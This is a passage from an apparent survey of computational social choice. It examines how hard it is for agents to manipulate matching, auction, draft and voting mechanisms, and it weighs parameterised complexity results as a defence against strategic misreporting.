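2. For each matching, list which choice each man got, starting with the most popular man, and make a similar list for the women.
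3. Compare the two lists entry by entry, and score the matching by whichever list has the larger number at the first difference.
4. Compare the scores of the two matchings in the same way, and select the one with the smaller number at the first difference.

Swapping the men and the women does not change the result, so neither side gets the usual advantage of proposing. The mechanism is NP-hard to manipulate because a man may need to influence the popularity vote among the women, and the single transferable vote is itself NP-hard to manipulate. Lying is easy if the designer instead adds up everyone's ranks for their partners and picks the matching with the lower total. A man ranks his partner from the men's best matching first and his partner from the women's best matching last.

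Pini and colleagues warn that their results cover only the worst case and may not apply to the preferences people really have. The protection also comes from a voting rule that may offer little of it. In *Is Computational Complexity a Barrier to Manipulation?*, Walsh (2010) reports experiments on millions of elections using the single transferable vote and the veto rule. Almost all were either easy to manipulate or easy to prove impossible to manipulate. *Manipulating the outcome of stable matching and roommates problems* (Bérczi, Csáji and Király, 2022) instead discusses outsiders who bribe participants to change their preferences.

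### Popular and rank-maximal matchings

When only the agents have preferences, an authority might choose a popular matching, one that no other matching would beat in a vote among the agents. Some sets of preferences have no popular matching and others have several. Nasre (2013), in *Popular Matchings*, assumes that the authority may pick any popular matching. A manipulator therefore wants a report under which every popular matching gives her a post at least as good as the best she could get by reporting truthfully. Unless that post is already her first choice, at least one popular matching must also give her a better one.

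If rankings have no ties, a popular matching gives each agent either her first choice or her favourite among the posts that nobody ranks first. Only these two entries on her list matter. Suppose agents 1 and 2 both rank x first, while agent 1 ranks y second and agent 2 ranks z second. Agents 3 and 4 both rank v first and w second. Agent 1 gets x in some popular matchings and y in others. If she claims w is her second choice, she always gets x, because agents 3 and 4 must get v and w.

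Nasre showed that an agent can find the best lie of this kind in time proportional to the size of the input when there are no ties, and in O(√n·m) time when there are ties. Here n is the number of agents and posts, and m is the total number of entries on the agents' lists. Finding the lie is about as fast as finding a popular matching.

A rank-maximal matching gives as many agents as possible their first choice, then as many as possible their second choice, and so on. *Manipulation Strategies for the Rank-Maximal Matching Problem* (Ghosal and Paluch, 2017) describes a simple lie for an agent who is not guaranteed her first choice. If preference lists have no ties, she moves her favourite post that nobody else ranks first to the top of her list. She is then certain to get it, because giving it to her adds a first choice without taking one from anybody else.

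This lie guarantees her a post at least as good as the best one, other than her first choice, that she could get by being honest. She needs to know only what everyone else ranks first. It may not be the best lie, and in one of Ghosal and Paluch's examples a different report gets the manipulator her true first choice. They also give a method for making the worst post she could get as good as possible, but she needs to know everyone's full rankings to use it.

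### Auctions that are hard to manipulate

In an auction where people bid for bundles of items, finding the allocation with the highest total value is NP-hard. A designer can replace the exact calculation in the Vickrey-Clarke-Groves (VCG) mechanism with a fast approximation, but this usually makes lying profitable. Dobzinski and Nisan (2006) proved in *Approximations by Computationally-Efficient VCG-Based Mechanisms* that for submodular bidders and m items, fast truthful mechanisms with VCG payments cannot guarantee an approximation factor better than the order of m<sup>1/6</sup>, even though fast algorithms that ignore incentives achieve a constant factor.

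Sanghvi and Parkes (2004), in *Hard-to-Manipulate VCG-Based Auctions*, proposed making manipulation computationally hard rather than ruling it out. They showed how to modify any fast allocation algorithm so that finding a profitable lie is NP-hard, even if each bidder wants only one particular bundle. In that case, the modified algorithm makes two extra checks. It accepts any remaining bids that still fit, and if one bid is worth more than the whole allocation, it accepts that bid instead. These checks never lower the total value and add little to the running time.

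The hardness comes from the payments. If the others are honest and the mechanism selects allocation k, bidder i's utility is

$$u_i = \sum_j v_j(k) - C_i,$$

where $v_j(k)$ is bidder j's true value for what he receives and $C_i$ is the total value the others would get without bidder i. She cannot affect $C_i$, so a lie helps her only if it leads the algorithm to an allocation with a higher total value. To find one, she has to solve the problem that was too hard for the auctioneer.

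In the proof, the manipulating bidder bids on extra items that only certain rivals need. This knocks those rivals out and steers the algorithm towards a better allocation, and the payment rule rewards her for the improvement. But when the other bidders are honest, every profitable lie raises the total value of the allocation, which undermines the case for wanting hardness to prevent such lies.

Sanghvi and Parkes also considered bidders who use several false names, which can be profitable even if the auctioneer finds the best allocation exactly. They proved that finding a profitable set of false-name bids is NP-hard even with only two real bidders. In their construction, one bidder wants all the items and can profit only by splitting them into groups of three that the other bidder values at 1 each. The drawback is that the auctioneer must also solve an NP-hard problem.

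### Where hardness appears

The table compares these mechanisms with sequential allocation. Unless otherwise noted, the problem is to find a profitable lie or decide whether one exists.

| Mechanism | Problem | Difficulty | Easy cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sequential allocation | Highest utility, or any gain | NP-hard | Any fixed number of agents; lexicographic or binary utilities |
| Probabilistic serial rule | Highest expected utility, or any gain | NP-hard | Two agents; lexicographic comparison; any fixed number of items |
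| Top trading cycles, several items each | Any gain | NP-complete | Manipulator owns a fixed number of items |
| Deferred acceptance, one place each | Best partner for one agent on the receiving side | Polynomial time | All |
| Deferred acceptance, students propose | Gain without trade-offs for a college | Polynomial time | All |
| Deferred acceptance, colleges propose | Gain without trade-offs for a college | At most 2<sup>q−1</sup> − 1 runs for q places | Small colleges |
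| Stable matching with the single transferable vote | Any gain | NP-complete | Some preferences make every stable mechanism easy to manipulate |
| Popular matching | Improve the set of possible posts | Polynomial time | All |
| Rank-maximal matching | Secure the best post not wanted first by others | Polynomial time | All |
| VCG with a modified fast algorithm | Any gain | NP-hard | No lie helps if the algorithm already finds the best allocation |
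| VCG with exact allocation | Gain from false names | NP-hard, even with two bidders | One item, where extra names cannot help |

Manipulation tends to be easy when an agent receives a single place and the mechanism uses only a small part of her ranking. Pini and colleagues' stable mechanism is an exception because they built a hard voting problem into it. Hardness arises more naturally when agents receive several items or shares of items, because an early choice can then affect many later ones.

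In several of the hard cases, the difficulty depends on a number that may be small in practice, such as the number of items the manipulator owns in top trading cycles or the number of agents in sequential allocation. The hardness proof for the probabilistic serial rule also needs more agents as the formula grows, so it does not show that the problem is hard for three agents.

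## When does manipulating sequential allocation become tractable?

A manipulator can find her best report quickly if there are few agents, she has few picks, or the other agents rank the items in almost the same order. Flammini and Gilbert looked for such cases because they considered NP-hardness "only a worst-case result", which gives little idea of which instances are easy. Their methods make some realistic drafts easy to manipulate. For others, the known upper bounds on running time are too high to show whether manipulation is easy.

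### Parameters, FPT and XP

A parameter is a number that measures some feature of an instance, such as the number of agents. NP-hardness relates a problem's difficulty only to the size of the whole input. Parameterised complexity also relates difficulty to parameters, which lets theorists classify NP-hard problems "on a much finer scale" (Bredereck, Chen and colleagues, 2014, *Parameterized Algorithmics for Computational Social Choice*).

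A problem is fixed-parameter tractable (FPT) for a parameter k if some algorithm solves every instance in time

$$f(k) \cdot (\text{input size})^c,$$

where f can be any computable function and the exponent c does not depend on k. A problem is in XP if some algorithm solves it in polynomial time for each fixed value of k, but the exponent may grow with k. Running times of 2<sup>k</sup> × m and m<sup>k</sup> show the difference:

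| Items (m) | Parameter (k) | 2<sup>k</sup> × m | m<sup>k</sup> |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2 | 400 | 10,000 |
| 100 | 5 | 3,200 | 10<sup>10</sup> |
| 100 | 10 | 102,400 | 10<sup>20</sup> |
| 200 | 10 | 204,800 | 10<sup>23</sup> |

A computer that performs a billion steps a second would take about 3,000 years to perform 10<sup>20</sup> steps. When k is 10, doubling the number of items, m, doubles 2<sup>k</sup> × m but multiplies m<sup>k</sup> by 1,024.

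Every FPT problem is also in XP. *Schulze and Ranked-Pairs Voting are Fixed-Parameter Tractable to Bribe, Manipulate, and Control* (2012), which studies two voting rules based on head-to-head contests, calls XP "a far less attractive class" and notes that brute force is often enough to put a voting problem in it. But an FPT algorithm can also be useless in practice, because f(k) may be enormous. Bredereck and colleagues point out that many FPT results for elections with few candidates rely on a general theorem on integer programming, and that the resulting algorithms are so slow that the results mainly serve to classify problems.

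Parameterized complexity is a more informative test than NP-hardness of whether hardness protects a mechanism. Aziz and colleagues' proof uses drafts with many agents and many items, so it does not show whether the difficulty comes from the number of agents, the number of items or the way the agents' preferences conflict. If the problem is FPT for some parameter, it can be hard only when that parameter is large, and a designer can check whether it is large in her own setting.

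### Three features of a draft

Flammini and Gilbert studied three parameters. One is the number of agents, n, which is small when a few heirs divide the contents of a house. Another is the number of picks the manipulator has, p. They compare p to a budget, since she can manipulate more if she has more picks. With a single pick, she cannot gain at all. In practice, p can be much smaller than the number of items, and even smaller than n.

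Their third parameter measures how alike the other agents' preferences are. The range of an item is one plus the difference between the highest and lowest rank that non-manipulating agents give it:

$$\text{range}(i) = \max_{a \neq 1} \text{rank}_a(i) - \min_{a \neq 1} \text{rank}_a(i) + 1.$$

The parameter, r, is the largest range of any item. In the earlier four-item example, agent 2 ranks the items c, d, a, b and agent 3 ranks them a, b, c, d. Each item's positions in the two rankings are two places apart, so r is 3. If r is 1, all the other agents have the same ranking and behave like a single opponent, so the method for two agents works. Flammini and Gilbert expected r to be a useful parameter because people's preferences are often correlated.

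Using the average range instead would not work, because the problem is NP-hard even when the average is at most 2. Adding many worthless items that everyone ranks last, in the same order, lowers the average range of a hard instance without making the original problem any easier.

The maximum range has the opposite weakness. De, Mittal and colleagues (2023) note in *Parameterized Aspects of Distinct Kemeny Rank Aggregation* that a single polarizing candidate can raise it considerably. They also simulated groups of 10 to 200 voters ranking ten candidates, with each voter's ranking a random variation on a common one. When voters disagreed most, two voters ordered about 4 of the 45 pairs of candidates differently on average, yet the maximum range was between 5 and 6. It fell to about 3 when two voters disagreed on roughly one pair. Broad agreement therefore doesn't guarantee a small r.

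### Leaving the picks unnamed

When the manipulator has few picks, she can simply check every bundle with Bouveret and Lang's polynomial-time test. With p picks, she has to apply it to

$$\binom{m}{p}$$

sets, which is never more than m<sup>p</sup>. The problem is therefore in XP for the number of picks. In the four-item example, there are six bundles to check.

For the other parameters, Flammini and Gilbert use dynamic programming, which breaks a problem into smaller ones, solves each once and stores the answers. Their main idea is to put off deciding which items the manipulator, agent 1, takes. On her turn, the algorithm records only that she has taken something. It decides whether she took a particular item when another agent wants that item.

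Each state of the algorithm is a pair (k, S). The set S contains the items that other agents have taken and those that the algorithm has already assigned to agent 1. The number k counts agent 1's other picks, for which the algorithm has not yet chosen items. Since |S| + k turns have passed, the picking sequence determines whose turn is next.

Let V(k, S) be the highest value that agent 1 can still get from items outside S, including her k unnamed ones. If it is agent 1's turn,

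$$V(k,S) = V(k+1,S).$$

If it is another agent's turn, let x be that agent's favourite item outside S, and let u(x) be its value to agent 1. If k is 0, agent 1 cannot have x, so the other agent takes it:

$$V(0,S) = V(0, S \cup \{x\}).$$

If k is greater than 0, there are two possibilities, and the algorithm keeps the better one:

$$V(k,S) = \max\{\,u(x) + V(k-1, S \cup \{x\}),\; V(k, S \cup \{x\})\,\}.$$

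In the left term inside the brackets, agent 1 already has x, so one of her unnamed items is identified as x and the other agent still has to pick something. In the right term, the other agent takes x. Agent 1's items can be named late because nobody else had taken x and she could have picked it on any of her earlier turns. After the last turn, the only items outside S are her unnamed ones, so V is their total value.

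In the four-item example, the agents pick in the order 1, 2, 3, 1, and agent 1 values a, b, c and d at 5, 4, 3 and 1. After her first turn the state is (1, ∅), and agent 2 wants c.

- If agent 1 already has c, agent 2 takes d and agent 3 takes a. Agent 1 gets b on her last turn, for a total of 7.
- If agent 2 takes c, agent 3 wants a. If agent 1 already has a, agent 3 takes b and agent 1 gets d, for a total of 6.
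- If agent 2 takes c and agent 3 takes a, agent 1 ends up with b and d, for a total of 5.

The last case covers both taking b first and taking d first, which were separate rows in the earlier table. It makes no difference which she took, because nobody else wanted either item before her second turn. The reduction is small here, but in a long draft a huge number of histories can lead to the same state.

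The algorithm recovers the best report by retracing the better choice at each step. Agent 1 ranks her named items first, in the order other agents came to want them, and then her unnamed ones. In the example, she ranks c before b, as in the report c, b, a, d.

### Why there are few states

The running time depends on how many different sets S can arise. Four items have 16 subsets, but only six occur in the example. The number stays low because S is determined by one position in the ranking of each agent except the manipulator. This position, the agent's bookmark, is at her favourite item outside S. Every item above a bookmark must therefore be in S. An item enters S only when it is some agent's favourite remaining item, and that agent's bookmark then moves below it. So S consists of exactly the items above at least one bookmark.

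The positions of the n − 1 bookmarks therefore determine S. Each bookmark has at most m positions, so there are at most m<sup>n−1</sup> sets. For each set, k takes at most m values, which gives at most m<sup>n</sup> states. Processing a state takes about nm steps, so the running time is

$$O(n \cdot m^{n+1}).$$

The O means the formula leaves out constant factors. This running time puts the problem in XP for the number of agents. If three agents share 60 items equally, the formula gives about 39 million steps, which a computer can do in a fraction of a second. Checking all the roughly 4 × 10<sup>15</sup> bundles would be impractical.

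For ten agents and 60 items, the formula's value rises to about 4 × 10<sup>20</sup>. But if the agents share the items equally, each gets only six picks, so there are about 50 million possible bundles. Adding agents to a draft of fixed size slows the dynamic programme but leaves each agent with fewer bundles to check.

Flammini and Gilbert obtained a different bound in terms of both the number of agents and the number of picks. Without the manipulator, the other agents would take the items in a fixed order. Her picks can make them move down their lists sooner, but never later. After any number of turns, S therefore contains everything the others would have taken in their turns so far without her, plus at most p further items. Each bookmark then has at most p + 1 possible positions at any given time, which gives at most m(p + 1)<sup>n</sup> states over the whole draft.

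In this version, the algorithm compares each new state with all the earlier ones to remove duplicates, so the bound on its running time contains the square of the number of states:

$$O(m^3 (p+1)^{2n}).$$

The exponent of m is now fixed, so the problem is FPT for n and p combined.

When the other agents have similar preferences, their bookmarks stay close together. Suppose r is 3 and agent 2's bookmark is at the 50th item in her ranking. Every other non-manipulator ranks that item 52nd or higher, and because the item is outside S, their bookmarks must also be in 52nd place or higher. Any item in S that is below agent 2's bookmark must be above somebody else's, so agent 2 ranks it 53rd or higher. S therefore contains her first 49 items and possibly a few just below her bookmark.

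In general, those extra items all lie within 2r places of the bookmark, so each position of the bookmark allows at most 2<sup>2r</sup> sets. There are at most m positions and at most m values of k, which makes m<sup>2</sup>2<sup>2r</sup> states. With the pairwise comparisons, the running time is

$$O(m^5 2^{4r}).$$

The problem is therefore FPT for the maximum range alone, however many agents there are and however often the manipulator picks.

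Flammini and Gilbert also give a bound of O(m<sup>5</sup>(2r)<sup>2(n−2)</sup>), which they suggest may be better when there are few agents. With five agents and a range of 10, it reduces a factor of about 10<sup>12</sup> to 64 million. But in this case the bound that does not depend on preferences, n · m<sup>n+1</sup>, is still lower unless there are more than about 13 million items.

### Delaying the picks

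Xiao and Ling's algorithm for a fixed number of agents is based on delaying the manipulator's turns. In one of their examples, the sequence is 1, 3, 2, 2, 1, and the rankings are:

- Agent 1: a, b, c, d, e
- Agent 2: c, b, e, d, a
- Agent 3: e, b, d, c, a

If agent 1 is honest, she gets a and d. If she takes b first, she gets b and a, because the others rank a last and leave it for her last turn. Nobody else would take b before agent 2's second turn, so she could get the same bundle under the less favourable sequence 3, 2, 1, 2, 1.

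Suppose agent 1's turns come as late as possible while still letting her get the best bundle. Each item she takes before the others have finished must then be the one the next agent is about to take, because otherwise she could have waited longer. Her best picks are therefore easy to find once the right delayed sequence is known. Xiao and Ling find that sequence with dynamic programming. If several ways of allocating the first few items leave the same problem for the remaining turns, the algorithm keeps only the one that is best for agent 1.

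The running time is O((m + 1)<sup>n+4</sup>), or about 3 × 10<sup>12</sup> steps for three agents and 60 items, compared with about 4 × 10<sup>7</sup> for Flammini and Gilbert's algorithm. Both methods rely on agent 1 not having to commit to an item until another agent is about to take it. For larger numbers of agents, Xiao and Ling suggest the honest report as an approximation, since it always yields at least half the highest possible utility.

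### An integer programme

Flammini and Gilbert also wrote the manipulator's problem as an integer programme, a standard form that general-purpose software can solve. Each variable $x_{it}$ is 1 if an agent takes item i on turn t, and 0 otherwise. The software maximizes the total value of the items taken on agent 1's turns. It has to assign exactly one item to each turn and one turn to each item, and it must make the other agents pick honestly. For every turn t that belongs to another agent, a, and every item i, the programme therefore requires

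$$x_{it} + \sum_{j \succ_a i} x_{jt} + \sum_{t' < t} x_{it'} \ge 1.$$

In words, either agent a takes i, or she takes an item j that she prefers to i, or i has already been taken. The programme has m<sup>2</sup> variables, which is 3,600 for 60 items and 32,400 for 180.

Flammini and Gilbert suggest that this may be faster than dynamic programming on some instances. There is a precedent in the Kemeny voting method, which selects the ranking that disagrees least with the voters' rankings. Bredereck and colleagues report that an integer programme for finding this ranking is much more efficient in practice than a dynamic programme, even though its theoretical running time is significantly worse.

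### What the methods assume

All these methods need the other agents' rankings as input. *On the Convergence of Iterated Round Robin* considers agents who can revise their reports after each trial run of round-robin but see only who received what, so they have to work out which rankings could have produced that allocation. Of three ways of acting on this limited information, the most cautious always leads agents to report honestly, while the other two can still lead them to manipulate.

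The manipulator also has to know the picking sequence, though with two agents, some kinds of randomness in the sequence do not protect the mechanism. Flammini and Gilbert cite a 2016 result that finding the best report is still easy if each agent picks once per round and a coin flip decides who goes first.

If all the agents plan ahead, having few of them may not make the problem easy. According to *Equilibria of Round-Robin*, nobody knows how hard it is to compute an equilibrium for a fixed number of agents greater than two, even if their utilities are additive. The paper proves that the problem is PSPACE-hard for just two agents if one has additive utilities and the other has submodular ones. Sports teams tend to have submodular preferences, since a second player for the same position is usually worth less than the first.

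Additive utilities matter for the dynamic programmes even when the other agents are honest. The state (k, S) does not record which items agent 1 has, so the algorithm must value each item separately. Checking every bundle does not require additivity, because the manipulator only needs to know how much each bundle is worth to her.

### Two drafts

Consider a draft in which 30 agents share 60 items and have two picks each, like the teams in the National Basketball Association's two-round draft. Compare it with one in which 12 agents share 180 items and have 15 picks each, as 12 friends might if they were choosing professional players for a fantasy football league. The table shows what each method guarantees, leaving out constant factors:

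| Method | 30 agents, 60 items | 12 agents, 180 items |
|---|---|---|
| Check every bundle | 1,770 bundles | 3 × 10<sup>21</sup> bundles |
| Dynamic programme, bound for n | 4 × 10<sup>56</sup> steps | 2.5 × 10<sup>30</sup> steps |
| Dynamic programme, bound for n and p | 9 × 10<sup>33</sup> steps | 5 × 10<sup>35</sup> steps |
| Dynamic programme, range of 2 | 2 × 10<sup>11</sup> steps | 5 × 10<sup>13</sup> steps |
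| Dynamic programme, range of 10 | 9 × 10<sup>20</sup> steps | 2 × 10<sup>23</sup> steps |

The 30-agent draft is easy to manipulate for anyone who knows the other rankings, so NP-hardness offers no protection here, even though the number of agents is fairly large. Even if each test took 100,000 steps, a computer could check all 1,770 bundles in a fraction of a second. A manipulator needs only one method that works, so it doesn't matter that most of the other bounds are astronomical.

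In the 12-agent draft, checking the bundles at a billion a second would take about 90,000 years. At a billion steps a second, the dynamic programme needs about 13 hours if the maximum range is 2, but the bound rises to more than six million years if it is 10. A range of 2 means that no two of the other 11 agents rank any of the 180 players more than one place apart, which is hard to imagine among real people. If one agent ranks a player 20th and another ranks him 69th, the maximum range is at least 50.

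These figures are upper bounds on how long an algorithm can take on any instance of the given kind. A low bound is enough to show that a draft is open to manipulation, but a high one does not show that it is safe, because the algorithm may finish much sooner and a better algorithm may exist.

The programme could check for duplicates faster by storing the states in a search tree, where each lookup takes about m steps, instead of comparing each new state with all the earlier ones. This lowers the range bound to the order of m<sup>3</sup>2<sup>2r</sup>. For the 12-agent draft with a range of 10, the bound is about 6 × 10<sup>12</sup> steps, which would take less than two hours instead of millions of years, although the computer might have to store three billion states. With a range of 50, the bound is still about 7 × 10<sup>36</sup> steps, too many to guarantee a practical running time.

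The manipulator may also settle for a lie that is not the best. *On the Convergence of Iterated Round Robin* considers agents who make only simple changes to their reports, such as swapping two items. A computer can quickly test all 16,110 possible swaps in a ranking of 180 items. In the four-item example, swapping a and c in the honest ranking gives the best report, though a single swap may not help in a larger draft. To show that the 12-agent draft is hard to manipulate, a designer would need a lower bound on the time any manipulation algorithm takes.

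## What do parameterised hardness results leave of the protection?

The known lower bounds for manipulating sequential allocation are weaker than a designer would want. Flammini and Gilbert proved that the problem is W[1]-hard when parameterised by either the number of agents or the number of picks the manipulator has. An FPT algorithm for either parameter alone is therefore unlikely, but the proofs don't show that a draft of any particular size is hard to manipulate.

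### What W[1]-hardness means

The best-known W[1]-hard problem is the clique problem, the earlier problem of finding k people in a network who are all friends with one another. Checking every group of k people takes about n<sup>k</sup> steps in a network of n people, so the problem is in XP with k as the parameter.

Phan and Purcell contrast it with vertex cover, where the task is to choose k people so that every friendship includes at least one of them. Vertex cover is also NP-hard, but FPT. An algorithm can take any uncovered friendship and try each of the two friends. After k choices it has either covered every friendship or failed, so it tries at most 2<sup>k</sup> combinations.

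Nobody knows a similar shortcut for clique, and theorists generally assume that none exists. A problem is W[1]-hard for a parameter if clique reduces to it so that the new parameter depends only on k, not on the size of the network. An FPT algorithm for the new problem would then give one for clique. Aziz and colleagues' reduction from 3-SAT cannot show W[1]-hardness for the number of agents or the manipulator's number of turns, because both grow with the formula.

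The assumption that clique is not fixed-parameter tractable (FPT) is stronger than P ≠ NP. If P equalled NP, clique would have a polynomial-time algorithm and therefore an FPT one, but clique might be FPT even if P and NP differ.

### Finding friends by picking items

Flammini and Gilbert's proof for the number of picks turns a network into a draft. There is an agent for each person and an agent for each friendship. There are also some extra agents, the collectors, who want only medium items. The items are of four kinds:

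| Item | One for each | Value to the manipulator | Other agents who want it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best | Person | 4 | That person's agent, as a first choice |
| Good | Friendship | 3 | That friendship's agent, as a first choice |
| Medium | Person | 2 | That person's agent and the agents for that person's friendships, if their first choices are gone; the collectors |
| Worst | Friendship | 1 | That friendship's agent, if its good item and both friends' medium items are gone |

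If the network has n people, there are n − k − 1 collectors. The draft proceeds as follows:

1. The manipulator picks k items. She takes best items, which selects k people.
2. Each person's agent picks one item. The agents for the selected people have lost their best items, so they take their medium items.
3. The manipulator picks k(k − 1)/2 items, which is the number of friendships among k people who are all friends. She takes good items, which selects friendships.
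4. Each friendship's agent picks one item. If its good item is gone, it takes a medium item belonging to one of the two friends, if there is one left.
5. Each collector takes a medium item.
6. The manipulator picks one more item, and the other agents share whatever remains.

After step 2 there are n − k medium items left, one more than the collectors need. The manipulator therefore gets a medium item at the end only if no friendship's agent takes one in step 4. For this to happen, both people in every friendship she selected must be among the k people she selected, whose medium items are already gone. Since she selected k(k − 1)/2 friendships, those k people must all be friends with one another.

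For example, suppose there are five people, 1 to 5. 1, 2 and 3 are all friends with each other, 3 is friends with 4, and 4 is friends with 5. If k is 3 and the manipulator selects 1, 2 and 3 and their three friendships, the agents for those friendships have to take worst items. The medium items of 4 and 5 are left. The single collector takes one and the manipulator gets the other, for a total of 23. If she selects 3, 4 and 5, they have only two friendships among them, so for her third good item she might take the one for the friendship between 2 and 3. That friendship's agent then takes 2's medium item, the collector takes 1's, and the manipulator gets a worst item, for a total of 22.

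The manipulator has k(k + 1)/2 + 1 picks regardless of the network's size, as a proof of W[1]-hardness requires. The result also covers deciding whether any profitable lie exists, and it holds even though nobody else in these drafts has more than two picks.

Still, these drafts are easier to manipulate than the number of bundles suggests. With k = 10 the manipulator has 56 picks, but she can find her best report by searching only through groups of ten people. The proof therefore does not rule out algorithms that are much faster than checking every bundle.

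### Few agents and very long drafts

For the number of agents, Flammini and Gilbert used a version of clique in which every person has one of k colours and the k friends must all have different colours. The draft has k(k + 1) + 2 agents, however large the network is. Each person has a number, and each colour has a pile of items. The manipulator selects a person by taking an amount corresponding to their number from their colour's pile. The more she takes, the sooner the other agents use up the pile and move on to other items. For each pair of colours, two agents then work through the same list, and how far they get depends on the sum of the two numbers she chose. The numbers form a Sidon sequence, in which no two pairs have the same sum, so each sum identifies two people. The items are valued so that she gets the highest possible total only if every sum belongs to a pair of friends.

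Encoding people as amounts makes the drafts very long. A network of 30 people in three colours becomes a draft with 14 agents and about 112,000 items, of which the manipulator gets about 60%. Yet a computer could almost instantly check every way to choose one person of each colour from that network, since there are at most 1,000.

The manipulator in this example also gets within 0.003% of her highest possible utility if she starts with the most valuable items, whichever people she selects. The theorem covers only the search for the best report, so it does not show that finding a profitable lie is W[1]-hard when there are few agents.

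### Two readings of the evidence

One can read such results as restoring some of the protection that the algorithms took away. Phan and Purcell (2018) took this view of top trading cycles with several items per agent. They wrote that an algorithm that is FPT in the number of items the manipulator owns would make the mechanism unattractive, so they regarded their XP algorithm as bad news and their W[1]-hardness proof as good news.

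Phan and Purcell (2022), in *The parameterized complexity of manipulating Top Trading Cycles*, strengthened the hardness result by showing that the problem is W[P]-complete. This makes it one of the hardest problems in W[P], a class that contains W[1]. Roughly, problems in W[P] involve choosing k things out of n, where the choice can be checked quickly. In the proof, the manipulator acquires k items she doesn't want, which corresponds to turning on k switches in a logical circuit, and she profits only if the circuit's output turns on. Manipulation by a group is also W[P]-hard with the group's size as the parameter, even if each member owns only three items.

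Phan and Purcell conclude that manipulation is difficult in growing markets even if the number of items each agent owns is capped. This is too strong, because their own algorithm runs in polynomial time for any fixed cap. For an agent who owns k items, it tries every ordered bundle of k items. In a market with 1,000 items, that takes about a million runs of the mechanism for an agent who owns two items, a billion for one who owns three and 10<sup>30</sup> for one who owns ten. The hardness result gives some reason to think that agents with many items will struggle, but an agent who trades two shifts can use the algorithm.

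Flammini and Gilbert had hoped that complexity could be a barrier to manipulating sequential allocation, but they concluded that agents can manipulate it "efficiently for a wide range of instances". They based this on their algorithms for drafts with few agents, few picks or similar preferences.

The running times only partly support this conclusion. They show that some realistic drafts are easy to manipulate, but for the earlier draft with 12 agents and 15 picks each, the published bounds are far too high to be useful unless the other agents' rankings are almost identical.

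But those bounds are loose. If the dynamic programme stores its states in a search tree, as suggested earlier for the range bound, the bound for agents and picks combined falls to the order of

$$m^2 (p+1)^n.$$

For the 12-agent draft this is about 9 × 10<sup>18</sup> steps, down from 5 × 10<sup>35</sup>. A computer performing a billion steps a second would need about 290 years, compared with 90,000 years to check every bundle. It might also have to store hundreds of trillions of states, so the attack is still impractical, but one simple change has removed most of the apparent protection.

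The less favourable reading is more convincing for drafts of realistic size. W[1]-hardness concerns what happens as a parameter grows without limit, while a designer needs to know what happens at the values her own mechanism will face. The main types of result differ in how much they reveal about this:

| Result for a parameter k | What it shows about manipulation |
|---|---|
| FPT | Feasible for small k, even with many items, if f(k) is not too large |
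| XP | Polynomial for each fixed k, but possibly impractical for all but the smallest values |
| W[1]-hard | No FPT algorithm, if the assumption about clique is true; nothing about any particular value of k |
| NP-hard for a fixed k | Hard in the worst case even when k is that small, unless P = NP |

### Bribery in matching markets

Similar results exist for stable matching. *Bribery and Control in Stable Marriage* (Boehmer, Bredereck and colleagues, 2020) studies an outsider who influences the matching by changing other people's preference lists or by deciding who takes part. The number of changes the outsider can make is a natural parameter and is often small, although this kind of manipulation differs from an agent misreporting her own preferences.

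Boehmer and colleagues combined five kinds of change with three goals to get 15 problems. Six are solvable in polynomial time and nine are NP-hard. Six of the NP-hard problems are also W[1]-hard or W[2]-hard when parameterised by the budget (W[2] contains W[1] and is probably larger). All 15 are in XP, so an outsider who can make only one or two changes may still be able to find the right ones by exhaustive search. The researchers compare hardness to a shield, but acknowledge that it protects only in the worst case and that their parameterised results strengthen that protection only slightly.

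Two of the W[1]-hard problems offer very different amounts of protection. In both, the outsider wants a particular pair to be together in at least one stable matching. If he can rewrite whole preference lists, it is W[1]-hard to find the smallest number of lists to rewrite, but a polynomial-time algorithm finds a solution with at most twice that number. An outsider who is able to rewrite that many lists doesn't need to solve the hard problem. If he can only swap neighbouring entries in a list, even approximating the smallest number of swaps is hard. For n men and n women, no FPT algorithm can guarantee a solution within a factor of n<sup>0.99</sup> of the smallest number, unless clique is FPT.

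### Elections with few candidates

In voting, an obvious parameter is the number of candidates, since many elections have only a few. Conitzer and Walsh point out that a single manipulator then has only a fixed number of possible ballots, m! for m candidates. With five candidates, she can try all 120 ballots.

The single transferable vote is NP-hard to manipulate, but an algorithm can find, in O(n · 1.62<sup>m</sup>) time, every candidate a single voter could get elected, where n is the number of voters and m the number of candidates. With 20 candidates, 1.62<sup>m</sup> is only about 15,500, compared with 2.4 × 10<sup>18</sup> possible ballots. The problem is therefore fixed-parameter tractable (FPT) in the number of candidates, and here the factor 1.62<sup>m</sup> is small enough for the algorithm to be useful.

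Ranked pairs is a voting rule that fixes the results of head-to-head contests in order of their margins, skipping any that contradict earlier ones. Its supporters had praised it because manipulation, bribery and several other kinds of interference are NP-hard under it. According to *Schulze and Ranked-Pairs Voting are Fixed-Parameter Tractable to Bribe, Manipulate, and Control*, this resistance is "quite fragile", because all these problems are FPT in the number of candidates. The algorithms go through every pattern of results that would make the target win, and use an integer program to check whether the manipulators can produce each one. The number of patterns depends only on the number of candidates, but it is large, so the result is better evidence of where the difficulty comes from than of what a manipulator could do in practice.

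A coalition has more possibilities to consider. If its members' votes count equally, only the number who submit each ranking matters. With 100 manipulators and three candidates, there are about 97 million combinations, which a computer can check. With four candidates, there are more than 10<sup>24</sup>, although the number is still polynomial in the size of the coalition.

Weighted votes can make manipulation NP-hard even for a small, fixed number of candidates, such as three under the veto rule. For ranked pairs, the problem is NP-complete with five or more candidates but polynomial with four or fewer. Such results are stronger evidence for the defence than W[1]-hardness because they apply to elections with realistic numbers of candidates. But this hardness depends on the weights. The veto problem is easy when the weights are small, and the ranked-pairs problem is FPT when parameterised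 by both the number of candidates and the number of different weights.

### Coalitions that choose several winners

Elections with several winners are closer to allocation, because a manipulator has to compare bundles. *On Coalitional Manipulation for Multiwinner Elections* (Bredereck, Kaczmarczyk and Niedermeier, 2018) gives the example of a seven-member jury that chooses two pieces of music for a graduation ceremony. Each member approves two pieces. Three juniors approve the same film and video-game music, two seniors approve two pieces by Mozart, and the other two approve two by Beethoven. The juniors' choices win with three votes each. If all four seniors instead approve one piece by Mozart and one by Beethoven, those two win.

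A coalition can find the joint manipulation that maximizes its members' total utility in polynomial time, but finding the one that makes its least satisfied member as well off as possible is NP-hard. The latter problem is also W[1]-hard when parameterised by the number of manipulators and the number of winners combined. This is a stronger kind of hardness result than those for sequential allocation, where the problem is FPT in the number of agents and the number of picks combined.

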